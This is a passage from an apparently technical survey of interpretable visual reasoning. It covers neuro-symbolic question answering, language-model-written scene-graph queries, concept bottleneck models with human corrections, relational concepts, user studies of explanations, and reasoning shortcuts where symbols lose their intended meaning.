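On CoGenT, the detectors had learned to recognize shapes partly by colour. Mascharka and colleagues could see the same problem in TbD-net's masks, where the module for "cube" skipped a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. TbD-net identified shapes correctly 90% of the time in familiar colours and 22% of the time in swapped ones. NS-VQA scored 63.9% on the swapped colours. Yi and colleagues then gave it a separate shape network that takes only grey-scale images, and accuracy rose to 98.4% without any training on the new combinations. The rest of the system could stay the same because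 shape is a separate column in its table.

Perception is much harder in photographs. CLEVR has three shapes, two materials and eight colours, whereas for GQA's photographs Yang, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning*, needed 1,703 object categories, 618 attributes and 311 relations. They trained a new scene graph generator for NS-VQA, and the system then answered 28.8% of GQA's test questions correctly, while the other systems they list scored between 49.7% and 63.2%. Most of the failures they examined came from defective graphs. When they ran their predicted programs on perfect graphs, accuracy was over 95%.

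NS-VQA suffers more than other systems from a bad graph because it keeps only the most probable label for each thing. If the generator labels a streetlight "pole", a filter for streetlights returns nothing, even if "streetlight" was a close second. Yang and colleagues therefore built a system that keeps the scores for every label, and found that this worked better than fixed labels. Amizadeh and colleagues also calculate with probabilities. To decide whether at least one object fits a description, their system computes

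$$\Pr(\text{exists}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the probability that object $i$ fits. If two objects might be the chair in question, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The trace becomes longer, since each step now returns a list of probabilities instead of one or two objects, and in a photograph with 30 objects few people would read all of it.

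The other systems do better partly because they can guess. When Yang and colleagues replaced the features of all objects with random numbers, NS-VQA's accuracy fell to 7%, but three other systems still answered between 33% and 38% of the questions correctly, presumably from the wording alone. Amizadeh and colleagues compared their logic with LXMERT, an end-to-end model that used the same detected features. LXMERT correctly answered 38% of the questions that the logic got wrong even with the true program, but missed 18% of those that the logic answered correctly. Overall, LXMERT's accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 51.5% for the logic. Amizadeh and colleagues attribute LXMERT's success on the questions that the logic got wrong to its extensive training on other images and text.

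Another way to handle photographs is to drop the labels. Shi and colleagues did this and reached 67.5% on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, slightly more than a well-known model without a graph (66.3%). But the nodes of their graph are feature vectors and its edges are pairs of those vectors, so it contains no triplets that a person could read. Their system also feeds the question directly into the final step, so it could answer without using the graph.

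These GQA results are all from 2020. Newer detectors would probably lose less, but they are unlikely to have closed the gap, because even the most precise graphs in the 2026 comparison of vision-language models on everyday photographs missed nearly four fifths of the annotated relations.

### Code and database queries from a language model

NS-VQA can only use the operations that its designers wrote, and it needs examples of programs. *Visual programming* avoids both limits by having a general language model write code that calls ready-made vision tools. VisProg and ViperGPT, both from 2023, are the best-known examples. For the question about the cube, the model might write something like this:

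```python
spheres = find(image, "large metal sphere")
cubes = find(image, "cube")
right = [c for c in cubes if c.x > spheres[0].x]
answer = ask(right[0], "What colour is this?")
```

The third line is as easy to check as a step of NS-VQA. The other three call neural networks, and the code doesn't show how those networks work. How much a reader learns depends on how finely the language model divides the problem. If it writes only `ask(image, question)`, the program is easy to read but doesn't explain how the answer was reached. The example also takes the first sphere and the first cube without checking that there is only one of each. The "unique" step in NS-VQA would have checked this.

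A language model can also write queries for a scene graph that already exists. In *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*, Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025) did this for robots. In their layered graphs, regions such as a lounge or a courtyard contain small patches of ground, which in turn contain objects. The larger of their two graphs covers about a kilometre of a summer camp and has 314 objects, 15,944 patches and 124 regions. Written out in full, it would take about 17 million tokens, too many for most language models to process at once.

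Ray and colleagues stored the graphs in a database and had the language model write queries in Cypher, a language for searching graphs. To find the bag in the lounge, it could write:

```
MATCH (r:Room {class: "lounge"})-[:CONTAINS*]->(o:Object {class: "bag"})
RETURN o.id
```

The asterisk makes the database search all the layers between the room and the object. The database can also count objects and measure distances, which language models often get wrong. If a query fails or returns too little, the model can write another one.

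They compared this method with two others. In one, the language model received the relevant parts of the graph as text. In the other, it wrote Python code that called functions from existing scene graph software. The table shows how often each method succeeded with GPT-4.1, on questions and on instructions that the model had to translate into a formal goal for the robot.

| Method | Questions, small graph | Questions, large graph | Instructions, small graph | Instructions, large graph |
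|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypher queries | 85% | 77% | 65% | 56% |
| Graph as text | 75% | 33% | 65% | 41% |
| Python code | 51% | 32% | 38% | 51% |

With 100 questions for each graph, Cypher's 10-point lead over text on the small graph could be due to chance, but its 44-point lead on the large graph could not. For instructions on the large graph, Cypher needed about 2,400 tokens of input plus 1,600 for the replies from the database, while the text method needed 582,000. The language model also made a big difference. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 94% and 83% of the questions with Cypher, while GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, answered 8% and 7%.

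The questions were about the contents of the graphs, so these scores measure how well the system uses a graph and provide little evidence of whether the graph matches the real place. The errors here come mainly from the program. Ray and colleagues found that all three methods did poorly on questions that cross the layers of the graph, and that GPT-4.1 often failed to use the Cypher feature that handles them. They attribute the poor results for Python partly to software functions that weren't designed for language models, whereas Cypher is common in the models' training text. This is only indirect evidence about visual programming, because the Python code searched a finished graph and didn't call any vision tools.

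A Cypher query is short, and a person who knows Cypher can check whether it matches the question. But the language model then writes the final answer from the database's output, and that answer may differ from what the database returned. To rule this out, a user also has to compare the answer with the output.

In a demonstration with a real robot, a user asked what objects it knew about and noticed that the graph listed a bag as a bicycle. The user pointed out the error in one ordinary sentence, the language model turned the correction into a query that changed the label, and the robot then fetched the bag. The correction required no retraining, but it depended on the user asking the right question and knowing what the object was.

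## Classifying images from named objects and relations, and letting people correct them

The robot fetched the right bag because its user corrected one label and the rest of the system used the corrected graph. People can correct an image classifier in the same way if it computes its decision only from named concepts. In simulations, correcting the concepts often makes such classifiers much more accurate. The gains are less certain when people make the corrections, and very few experiments have tested relations between objects.

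### Correcting a concept

A *concept bottleneck* works in two steps. The first step, $c$, turns the image $x$ into a list of scores for named concepts, and the second step, $g$, computes the decision $y$ from that list alone:

$$y = g(c(x))$$

Because $g$ receives nothing else, a person can replace a concept's wrong value with the right one and have the model recompute the decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) calls this *test-time intervention*. In its experiment on knee X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the model's root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

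Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a girl is flying a kite, and computes this score with invented weights:

$$s = 3\,c_{\text{holding}} - c_{\text{next to}} + c_{\text{outdoors}} - 2$$

The model outputs "flying a kite" if $s$ is positive. In the photograph, the girl is standing beside the kite without touching it, but the model has wrongly labeled their relation as "holding".

| | Girl holding kite | Girl next to kite | Outdoors | $s$ | Output |
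|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | flying a kite |
| Corrected | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | not flying a kite |

Changing "holding" to "next to" flips the output. The person who made the change only had to look at the girl's hands. But the change affects only the concepts, so if the weights in $g$ are wrong, accurate concepts can still produce a wrong decision. A correction can even make the output worse if two errors had cancelled each other out.

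Researchers usually test interventions without people, by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated ones. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced one group of concepts after another, and accuracy rose with every group in models trained to limit *leakage*, where concept scores carry information beyond what the concepts' names describe. A model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much it responds to corrections. In the knee experiment, a version with a linear final step was about as accurate as the others before corrections but responded less to them.

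### What a flat list leaves out

If a model assigns high scores to "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", the image could contain a red cube and a blue sphere, or a blue cube and a red sphere, and $g$ can't distinguish the two. Relations have the same problem, because "man", "dog" and "chasing" fit both a man chasing a dog and a dog chasing a man. The kite classifier avoided this by having a separate concept for "girl holding kite". That works for a few combinations, but Lu and colleagues' vocabulary would need 700,000 such concepts.

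One remedy is to make a separate list for each object. The system in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), called OCB, uses an object detector to propose boxes and discards those that are too small, too large, too uncertain or too similar to a better one. A ready-made concept model based on CLIP then scores the whole image and each remaining box for words such as "fork" or "pelican". OCB combines these lists, and a linear layer, the only part that needs training, computes the class from a weighted sum of the scores.

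To test it, the OCB researchers built COCOLogic, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes defined by logical rules. For example, "Leash vs Licence" means a dog or a car but not both, and "Empty Seat" means a couch or chair but no person.

| Model | COCOLogic accuracy |
|---|---|
| One concept list for the whole image | 58.8% |
| The same, with more concepts active | 60.0% |
| OCB, boxes from SAM (general-purpose) | 62.4% |
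| OCB, boxes from Mask R-CNN (trained on COCO) | 68.8% |

Most of the improvement depends on Mask R-CNN, which has an advantage here because it learned to detect exactly the object categories whose annotations define the classes. With SAM, which finds objects of any kind, OCB gains only 2.4 points over a flat list with the same number of active concepts. The classes also range from 24 to 8,252 images, so these figures are weak evidence of performance on the rare ones. The comparison doesn't include an opaque classifier, so we can't tell how much the bottleneck reduces performance.

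OCB achieved its best result by adding up each concept's scores across the image and its boxes, which loses the link between objects and concepts that it was designed to keep. If one box contains "red" and "cube" and another contains "blue" and "sphere", the sums are the same as for a blue cube and a red sphere. OCB can preserve the link by keeping separate lists of scores for the image and each box, but its best accuracy then falls to 66.3%.

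Neither version represents relations between objects, and the classes in COCOLogic don't depend on them. The class "Occupied Interior" requires a couch or chair and at least one person, so a photograph of someone standing beside an empty chair would fit the rule.

### Concepts about two objects

Whether a hand wins at rock-paper-scissors depends on the other hand, so a model that examines one hand at a time can only guess. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this with concepts that take two objects as arguments, such as $\mathrm{larger}(u, v)$. One network scores each concept for every combination of objects. A template written by the designers lists the concepts that a decision may use, and the model applies the same final step $f$ to every possible choice of objects. For the decision "grandparent", this gives

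$$y(v_1, v_2) = \max_u\, f\big(\mathrm{parent}(v_1, u),\ \mathrm{parent}(u, v_2)\big)$$

Taking the maximum over $u$ checks whether any suitable $u$ exists. If $f$ is a logical "and", the model classifies Abe as Bart's grandparent because one choice, $u = \text{Homer}$, makes both concepts true. A reader can check those two statements and ignore every other choice of $u$.

In one version, the model learns the logical rule for $f$ from data. Barbiero and colleagues tested it on 200 images of rock-paper-scissors hands and 1,000 images of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked disks. The Tower of Hanoi task was to decide whether each disk was well positioned. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

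| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Flat concept bottleneck (best version) | 64.5 | 54.9 |
| Relational concepts with learned rules | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Opaque relational network | 100.0 | 98.8 |

The relational concepts cost almost nothing in accuracy, though both tasks are very simple compared with ordinary photographs. One of the learned rules for the Tower of Hanoi is

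$$\mathrm{top}(u_1, v) \land \mathrm{top}(v, u_2) \land \mathrm{larger}(v, u_1) \land \mathrm{larger}(u_2, v) \land \mathrm{larger}(u_2, u_1) \Rightarrow \mathrm{correct}(v)$$

In words, a disk is well positioned if the disk on top of it is smaller and the disk below it is larger. This is sensible, but another rule that Barbiero and colleagues print requires both $\mathrm{larger}(v, u_2)$ and $\mathrm{larger}(u_2, v)$. Two disks can't each be larger than the other, so either the printed rule contains a mistake or "larger" doesn't mean what its name suggests. Anyone who reads the rule can see this problem, which couldn't be seen from the accuracy of nearly 100.

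Barbiero and colleagues also simulated interventions by adding enough noise to the inputs to make about half of the concepts wrong, then restoring the true values. With a neural network as the final step, the relational model's score rose from 50 to 100 on the Tower of Hanoi and from 51 to 82 on rock-paper-scissors. A flat bottleneck with the same kind of final step reached only 60 and 48, because even perfect concepts about one object don't determine the answer. The version with learned rules reached 100 on both tasks, but this required correcting its rules as well as its concepts.

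### Graphs of image patches and negotiating agents

Naming every relation in advance is difficult when the classes are similar species of bird, which may have the same parts in slightly different arrangements. *Transitivity Recovering Decompositions* (TRD, 2023), by Chaudhuri, Mancini and colleagues, uses a graph whose nodes and edges have no names. TRD crops the main object from the photograph and takes 64 small random patches from the crop. The patches and the full crop become the nodes, and a network computes a feature vector for every node and edge. TRD builds a graph for each class by grouping similar nodes and edges from the training images.

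TRD then compares the image's graph $G_s$ with each class graph $G_p$ by calculating how much it would cost to turn one into the other:

$$h(G_s, G_p) = \alpha \Big( \sum_{u \in G_s} \min_{v \in G_p} \mathrm{cost}(u, v) + \sum_{v \in G_p} \min_{u \in G_s} \mathrm{cost}(u, v) \Big)$$

Each node is either paired with the node in the other graph that gives the lowest penalty or left out at a learned penalty. The term $\alpha$ adjusts for the number of nodes. The closer the match, the stronger the evidence for that class. Unlike CoReX, which explains already trained networks, TRD uses its graph to make the decision.

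Relational Proxies, the opaque counterpart to TRD, also combines patches but condenses their relations into a single vector. TRD, which uses a graph instead, was more accurate on all seven datasets that Chaudhuri and colleagues tested, by 0.05 to 1.1 percentage points. On CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, TRD scored 92.1% and Relational Proxies scored 92.0%.

The graph is harder to read than that result might suggest, because the lines joining its patches vary in strength but have no labels such as "longer than" or "above". A viewer may notice an obvious mistake, such as the link between a bird's wing and the sky in one published example, but cannot correct it by changing a label, for instance from "holding" to "next to".

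*Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) presents OCEAN, a system in which two neural agents agree on an image's class by pointing out objects to each other. A network first divides the image into *slots*, feature vectors that should each represent one object. The agents take turns choosing a slot and naming a class. Each agent's classifier receives only the slots that either agent has chosen so far, and the exchange ends when both name the same class with more than 70% confidence. During training, agents earn a larger reward for assigning more probability to the correct class. The readable output is the sequence of chosen objects and proposed classes, usually two to four steps long.

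Teoh and colleagues tested OCEAN on computer-generated scenes. In the CLEVR-Hans datasets, an irrelevant property accompanies some of the classes in training but not in the final test, so models that rely on it are less accurate in that test. The table shows accuracy in the final test and on Multi-dSprites, a simpler dataset.

| Dataset | OCEAN | Classifier that receives all slots | ResNet-18 (opaque) |
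|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 52.6% | 85.6% | 60.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 70.2% | 86.7% | 83.5% |
| Multi-dSprites | 79.8% | 92.7% | 83.2% |

OCEAN scores lower than both alternatives on every dataset, although Teoh and colleagues call its performance competitive. The closer comparison is the classifier that receives all slots, which scores 13 to 33 points higher. Teoh and colleagues attribute OCEAN's lower scores partly to the agents seeing only some of the objects, and partly to slots that don't separate size, colour and shape.

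OCEAN's explanations are also incomplete. The component that chooses the slots receives all of them from the start, so the sequence shows what the classifiers received but not why the agents chose those objects. For example, one CLEVR-Hans7 class requires three spheres on the left side of the image. OCEAN can select three spheres, but its output doesn't indicate that their position mattered.

### Studies of relational explanations

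Few studies appear to have directly tested whether relational explanations help people. The largest discussed here is *Explaining Machine Learned Relational Concepts in Visual Domains*, an online experiment in which 190 participants classified aerial views of ancient grave sites from an invented archaeological setting. The researchers varied whether participants received verbal explanations of the system's decisions and whether they received information about its errors. With explanations, participants understood the classification better, were more confident and trusted the system more, and person and system together performed better on new cases.

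Joint performance can improve without people catching more errors. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, a user accepts 70% of its correct decisions and rejects half of the wrong ones, making the right choice in $56 + 10 = 66$ cases. With explanations, the user trusts the system more and accepts 90% of its decisions, whether right or wrong. The right choices rise to $72 + 2 = 74$, but the user now catches only 2 of the 20 errors instead of 10. To tell whether an explanation helps with oversight, a study has to report results separately for the system's correct and incorrect decisions.

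Most studies of scene graphs have measured preference instead. *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering using Scene Graphs* (2019) had four internal workers rate explanations for about 220 questions. They were more satisfied when the explanations also used the answering model's visual attention. *SWORD* (2026) ran a blind comparison in which participants saw a three-dimensional scene with two predicted graphs, and they chose the new method's graph as more descriptive 74.3% of the time. *A Differentiable 3D Scene Graph Metric via Contextual Hellinger Triplet Geometry* (2026) ran a similar comparison, and participants again preferred the new method. These results suggest that the graphs have improved, but no participant had to use one to check a decision.

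OCEAN's survey came closer to testing understanding. Participants guessed the model's output from the explanation alone, and with OCEAN's explanations they were always right. With LIME, a common type of heatmap, they were right 92% of the time on one dataset and 100% on the other. Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each explanation would help them identify errors or biases, and they scored the two methods almost equally, with 4.3 for OCEAN and 4.2 for LIME. Teoh and colleagues don't state how many people took part, and they didn't test whether anyone could find an actual error.

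Two studies of visual question answering asked people to predict a model's mistakes, though neither specifically tested scene graphs. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), online workers predicted whether a model would answer correctly and what its answer would be. The explanations available at the time didn't improve either prediction. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Alipour, Schulze and colleagues found that explanations combining several formats helped users predict whether the system was right, especially when it was wrong. The kind of explanation therefore seems to matter, but these studies don't show whether named relations would help.

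### When people correct the concepts themselves

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of people using concept bottleneck models, one with 12 dermatology specialists and trainees and the other with 104 lay participants. In both, the model showed its concepts and its decision, and many participants could change a concept with a slider and see the decision update. The concepts were flat lists without relations.

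Each dermatology participant diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right about seven of the images. The seven participants who changed at least one concept were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the five who changed none, which is not a meaningful difference in a group this small.

Participants agreed with the model's original prediction in 81.8% of cases where they left the concepts alone, but in only 65.6% of cases where they intervened by changing one. Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions help people adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy. But participants chose when to intervene, and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the model.

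The lay participants played blackjack with advice from either an accurate model or a less accurate one. Some saw only the recommended move, some also saw the concepts, such as the value of their hand, and some could change those concepts.

| Average accuracy of moves | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

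Seeing the concepts helped, but the evidence is weak. Furby and colleagues obtained $p = 0.042$ with a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Interventions did not significantly improve accuracy. They did make people agree with the model more, and Furby and colleagues warn that this can become excessive trust.

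Only 23 of the 52 lay participants who could intervene used the sliders. Their 243 changes altered the model's recommendation 29 times, and the dermatology participants' 93 changes altered the diagnosis 14 times. Furby and colleagues classified about half of the changes in the skin study and two thirds in the blackjack study as adjustments rather than clear corrections. People often moved a slider to see what would happen, which may help them understand the model but doesn't correct it.

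Even when people made the concepts more accurate, the model's decisions often didn't improve. The main exception was the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the concepts people consider important and the ones the model gives weight to. For example, a dermatologist may correct a feature that would settle the diagnosis for a colleague but barely affects the model's output. Simulated interventions hide this problem because they replace whole groups of concepts, including ones a person wouldn't think to change.

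Evidence from explanations based on image parts is mixed too. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people labelled images with a model's help. Those who could choose which parts of the image the model should focus on were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for those who received fixed predictions. Participants often agreed with the model whether or not it was right. The graph of image patches in *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* did help people predict what a classifier would do, but people can do that well without knowing when the classifier is wrong.

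### How much of a graph a person can read

Furby and colleagues also cite a finding that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts at a time. That finding is about single concepts, and a triplet takes longer to check because it involves two objects and the direction of their relation. The average Visual Genome image, with 21 annotated relations, might still be manageable. VIZOR's graphs of indoor scenes average 276 edges, and few people would check them all. None of the studies above varied graph size and counted the errors people found, so there is no tested limit.

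If designers show only part of the graph, the hidden part may still affect the decision. TRD's published explanations show the six most important nodes, which can have at most 15 edges between them. The full graph has 65 nodes and 2,080 edges, all of which can contribute to the result.

Rules such as those of Barbiero and colleagues make it easier to shorten an explanation honestly. If the model decides that a disk is well positioned, one choice of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is enough to justify the decision, and the reader only has to check five statements. If it decides that no rule applies, the reader has to rule out every choice, which for ten disks and two variables means 100 combinations per rule. Decisions that depend on an absence are similarly hard to check. To verify "Empty Seat", a person has to confirm that nobody is in the photograph, and a list of detected objects isn't enough to confirm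 that.

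## When a symbol does not mean what its name says

A system can reach the right decision through wrong concepts. This can happen when training checks only the decision, because the network can then attach a concept's name to anything that leads to the right output. Researchers call the link between a symbol and the thing it names *grounding*. Bad grounding is harder to notice than an ordinary recognition error because it doesn't lower the system's accuracy.

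### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car. A network receives a dashcam image and outputs two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light". A fixed rule then computes the action:

$$\text{stop} \Leftrightarrow \text{pedestrian} \lor \text{red light}$$

Each training image is labelled with the correct action, "stop" or "go", but not with the concepts. The network could learn to output "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never output "pedestrian". The rule would still give the right action for every image, so nothing in training would correct this error, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

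If the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will be that there was a red light. The consequences are worse if someone changes the rule. Marconato and colleagues add an exception for emergencies, in which the car may proceed as long as there is no pedestrian. Here is what happens when an ambulance with this network meets a pedestrian:

| | Pedestrian | Red light | Action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
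| On the road | yes | no | stop |
| Network's output | no | yes | go |

The new rule is sensible, and the network works exactly as it did in training. A formal proof wouldn't prevent the accident either. An engineer could prove that the system never drives on when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof covers only the symbol, which is false here even though a person is in the road.

Shortcuts do no harm if people only need correct actions under the original rule and in similar conditions. They matter when someone reads the concepts, corrects them or uses them in another system, which are the main reasons for having named concepts.

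Detectors such as MotifNet are less prone to this problem because they learn from labelled objects and predicates, which tie each name to something in the image. The risk is greatest for systems such as NS-CL, which learn concepts from questions and answers.

### Counting the shortcuts

Let $c$ be the true values of the concepts in an image, $\beta(c)$ the label that the rule gives for them, and $a(c)$ the values that the network outputs. The intended map is the identity, $a(c) = c$. Any other map $a$ is a reasoning shortcut if

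$$\beta(a(c)) = \beta(c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in the training data}$$

With two yes-or-no concepts, there are four possible combinations. If all four occur in the training data, the network has these options:

| True pedestrian, red light | Action | Outputs that give the same action |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | go | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| 1, 0 | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
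| 1, 1 | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |

The choices in each row are independent, so $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ maps fit the labels, the intended one and 26 shortcuts. More images of the same kind wouldn't rule out any shortcuts, because the table already assumes that every combination occurs and that every label is correct. If no training image showed a pedestrian and a red light together, the network could output anything in the last row, and the number of maps that fit would rise to 36.

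The number of maps that fit grows quickly with each added symbol. Suppose the rule also includes "green light", and the car may go only if the light is green and there is no pedestrian or red light. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop". If all eight occurred in training, $7^7 = 823{,}543$ maps would fit.

Restricting what each concept can depend on reduces the number of mappings that produce the correct actions. Suppose the network computes "pedestrian" only from the part of the image that shows the road, as $f(p)$, and "red light" only from the part that shows the traffic light, as $g(r)$. When both are absent, the action is "go", so $f(0) = 0$ and $g(0) = 0$. When only a pedestrian is present, the action is "stop". Since $g(0) = 0$, this requires $f(1) = 1$. The same argument gives $g(1) = 1$, so $f$ and $g$ must both be the identity.

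This proof assumes that each part of the image is already matched to a concept, but a scene graph generator usually applies one classifier to every box. If that classifier learned only from the labels "stop" and "go", it could call every pedestrian either "pedestrian" or "red light", and do the same for every red light. All four combinations would fit the labels, including the one that swaps the two names. Separating the objects therefore removes many shortcuts, but doesn't by itself determine which name belongs to which object.

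### When "left of" and "right of" can trade places

Relations are vulnerable too, because many rules stay true when opposite relations are swapped. Imagine a system that looks at three objects in a row, A, B and C. It decides whether A is left or right of B, and whether B is left or right of C. Its training labels state only whether B is in the middle, which is the case exactly when the two relations are the same:

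$$\text{middle}(B) \Leftrightarrow \text{rel}(A, B) = \text{rel}(B, C)$$

A network that swaps the labels "left of" and "right of" can still answer every question about left and right correctly. But anyone who reads its graph will find "cup, left of, plate" wherever the cup is on the right.

Two of the four combinations of relations put B in the middle and two don't, so $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ maps fit the labels. If the network computes each relation separately from its own pair of objects, two maps remain, the identity and the swap. Marconato and colleagues obtain the same numbers for XOR, which is true when two values differ. Separate processing was enough for the pedestrian and the red light, but it can't exclude this swap because the rule treats left and right alike. A question that depends on direction, such as whether the cup is left of the plate, would exclude it.

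Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, test for this kind of symmetry by swapping pairs of symbols. If a swap leaves every rule satisfied, the rules don't determine what the two symbols mean, and the task fails. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts must pass, assuming that each network output has its own symbol. But a task can pass and still have shortcuts. For example, the rules might state only that "right" is a quarter turn clockwise from "ahead", "behind" from "right", and so on. Swapping any two directions breaks a rule, but replacing every direction with the next one clockwise breaks none. Takemura and colleagues give a similar example with three symbols.

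A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never predicting that its condition holds. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes an experiment in which a network has to learn the digit 6 without labelled examples. It receives the rule that an image shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never recognizing a 9 in an upside-down image, but then it learns nothing about 6. Similarly, a scene graph generator could satisfy the rule "if a person is riding a bicycle, the person is on the bicycle" by never outputting "riding".

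### How common shortcuts are

Marconato and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often shortcuts occur in practical systems, but they cite about ten papers in which researchers found them in systems trained in the standard way.

Much of this research uses *rsbench*, a collection of tasks that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They chose tasks that provably have shortcuts, so researchers can use rsbench to test how systems cope with shortcuts, but not to estimate how common shortcuts are in other tasks. Some tasks involve arithmetic with handwritten digits, and others involve traffic scenes or geometric shapes.

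Two of the shape tasks depend on relations. In CLE4EVR, the system has to decide whether at least two objects have the same colour and the same shape. If a network labels every red object blue and every blue object red, the same pairs still match. In Kand-Logic, it has to decide whether several images follow a common pattern, such as each having three shapes of one colour. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, a network can confuse colour with shape in this task when either is enough for the right answer.

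For each of eight such tasks, Takemura and colleagues counted the wrong assignments of symbols to network outputs that would still satisfy the rules. The last column includes only assignments that give every output a different symbol.

| Task | Outputs | Possible shortcuts | With a different symbol for each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
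| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kand-Logic (reduced) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

MNIST-Half shows why it helps to require a different symbol for each digit. Its training examples are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network can read the 2 as 3, the 3 as 2 and the 4 as 3 and still get every sum right. This reading uses the symbol 3 for both 2 and 4, so the stricter count excludes it.

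The table shows how many shortcuts are possible, not how often trained networks learn them. For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples, and a full training set might exclude many of the assignments. They also stopped counting at 10,000.

Ideally, designers would check a task for shortcuts before training. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of them is *coNP-complete*, for tasks with explicit rules and as many outputs as symbols. One wrong assignment that satisfies every rule is enough to show that a task has a shortcut, but showing that it has none means ruling out every wrong assignment. Their proof converts any logical formula into a set of rules whose shortcuts correspond to the formula's solutions. A method that could quickly certify every shortcut-free task could therefore quickly recognize every formula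 without a solution, and computer scientists know of no such method.

This result concerns the hardest cases, but on the eight tasks the search took about half a second or less. Removing the shortcuts was harder. A program that fixed the meaning of one output at a time needed 21 steps for BDD-OIA, one for each output, so it did no better than defining every symbol by hand. It found no solution for SDD-OIA in 100 steps, which is puzzling because fixing all 21 outputs should have been enough.

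### What the remedies cost

People can check whether a trained network has learned a shortcut by labeling the concepts in test images and comparing the labels with the network's outputs. Summary measures can miss a shortcut. One such measure, *concept collapse*, is the share of possible concept combinations that the network never outputs. A network that outputs "red light" for every reason to stop uses two of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights uses all four, so its collapse is 0, the best possible score.

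The table compares five remedies, based on the overview by Marconato and colleagues.

| Remedy | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People label concepts in many images | Prevented all shortcuts in digit and shape tasks, but not in BDD-OIA |
| Prototypes | A few labelled examples of each concept | Same results as concept labels |
| Several tasks at once | Labels for every additional task | Prevented all shortcuts in digit tasks, untested on the others |
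| Separate processing of objects | Boxes or segments, but no concept labels | Reduces the number of possible shortcuts, but some remained in Kand-Logic |
| Ensembles | Training 5 to 10 networks | Doesn't remove shortcuts, but marks doubtful concepts |

BDD-OIA is the only task in the overview with real dashcam images. Researchers tested four remedies on it, including concept labels and prototypes, and none prevented every shortcut.

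Concept labels can fail because a flexible network may learn the right outputs for the labelled combinations of concepts and wrong ones for the rest. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million. Processing each object separately reduces this work because what the network learns from a labelled pedestrian in one scene also applies to pedestrians in other scenes. Prototypes need even fewer labels because the network compares each input with the average of a few labelled examples. This works if images of the same concept have similar feature vectors.

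An additional task helps only if it rules out a misreading that the existing tasks allow. Marconato and colleagues discuss a network that learns to add from two examples, an image of 4 and 5 labeled 9 and an image of 3 and 2 labeled 5. The network could read the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6 and still get 9. They claim that also asking for the product leaves only the intended reading. But the network could still swap 4 and 5, because the sum and product would stay the same. Also asking whether the first digit is larger would rule out this swap.

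Ensembles are useful when the available labels don't determine what a symbol means. A method called bears trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to learn different concepts. One network may output "red light" for every reason to stop, while another outputs "pedestrian". Their averaged prediction is uncertain about both concepts but confident about "green light", on which all the networks agree. People can label the uncertain concepts first, which takes fewer labels than choosing concepts by a single network's uncertainty. However, the networks may agree on the wrong meaning if they have all learned the same shortcut.

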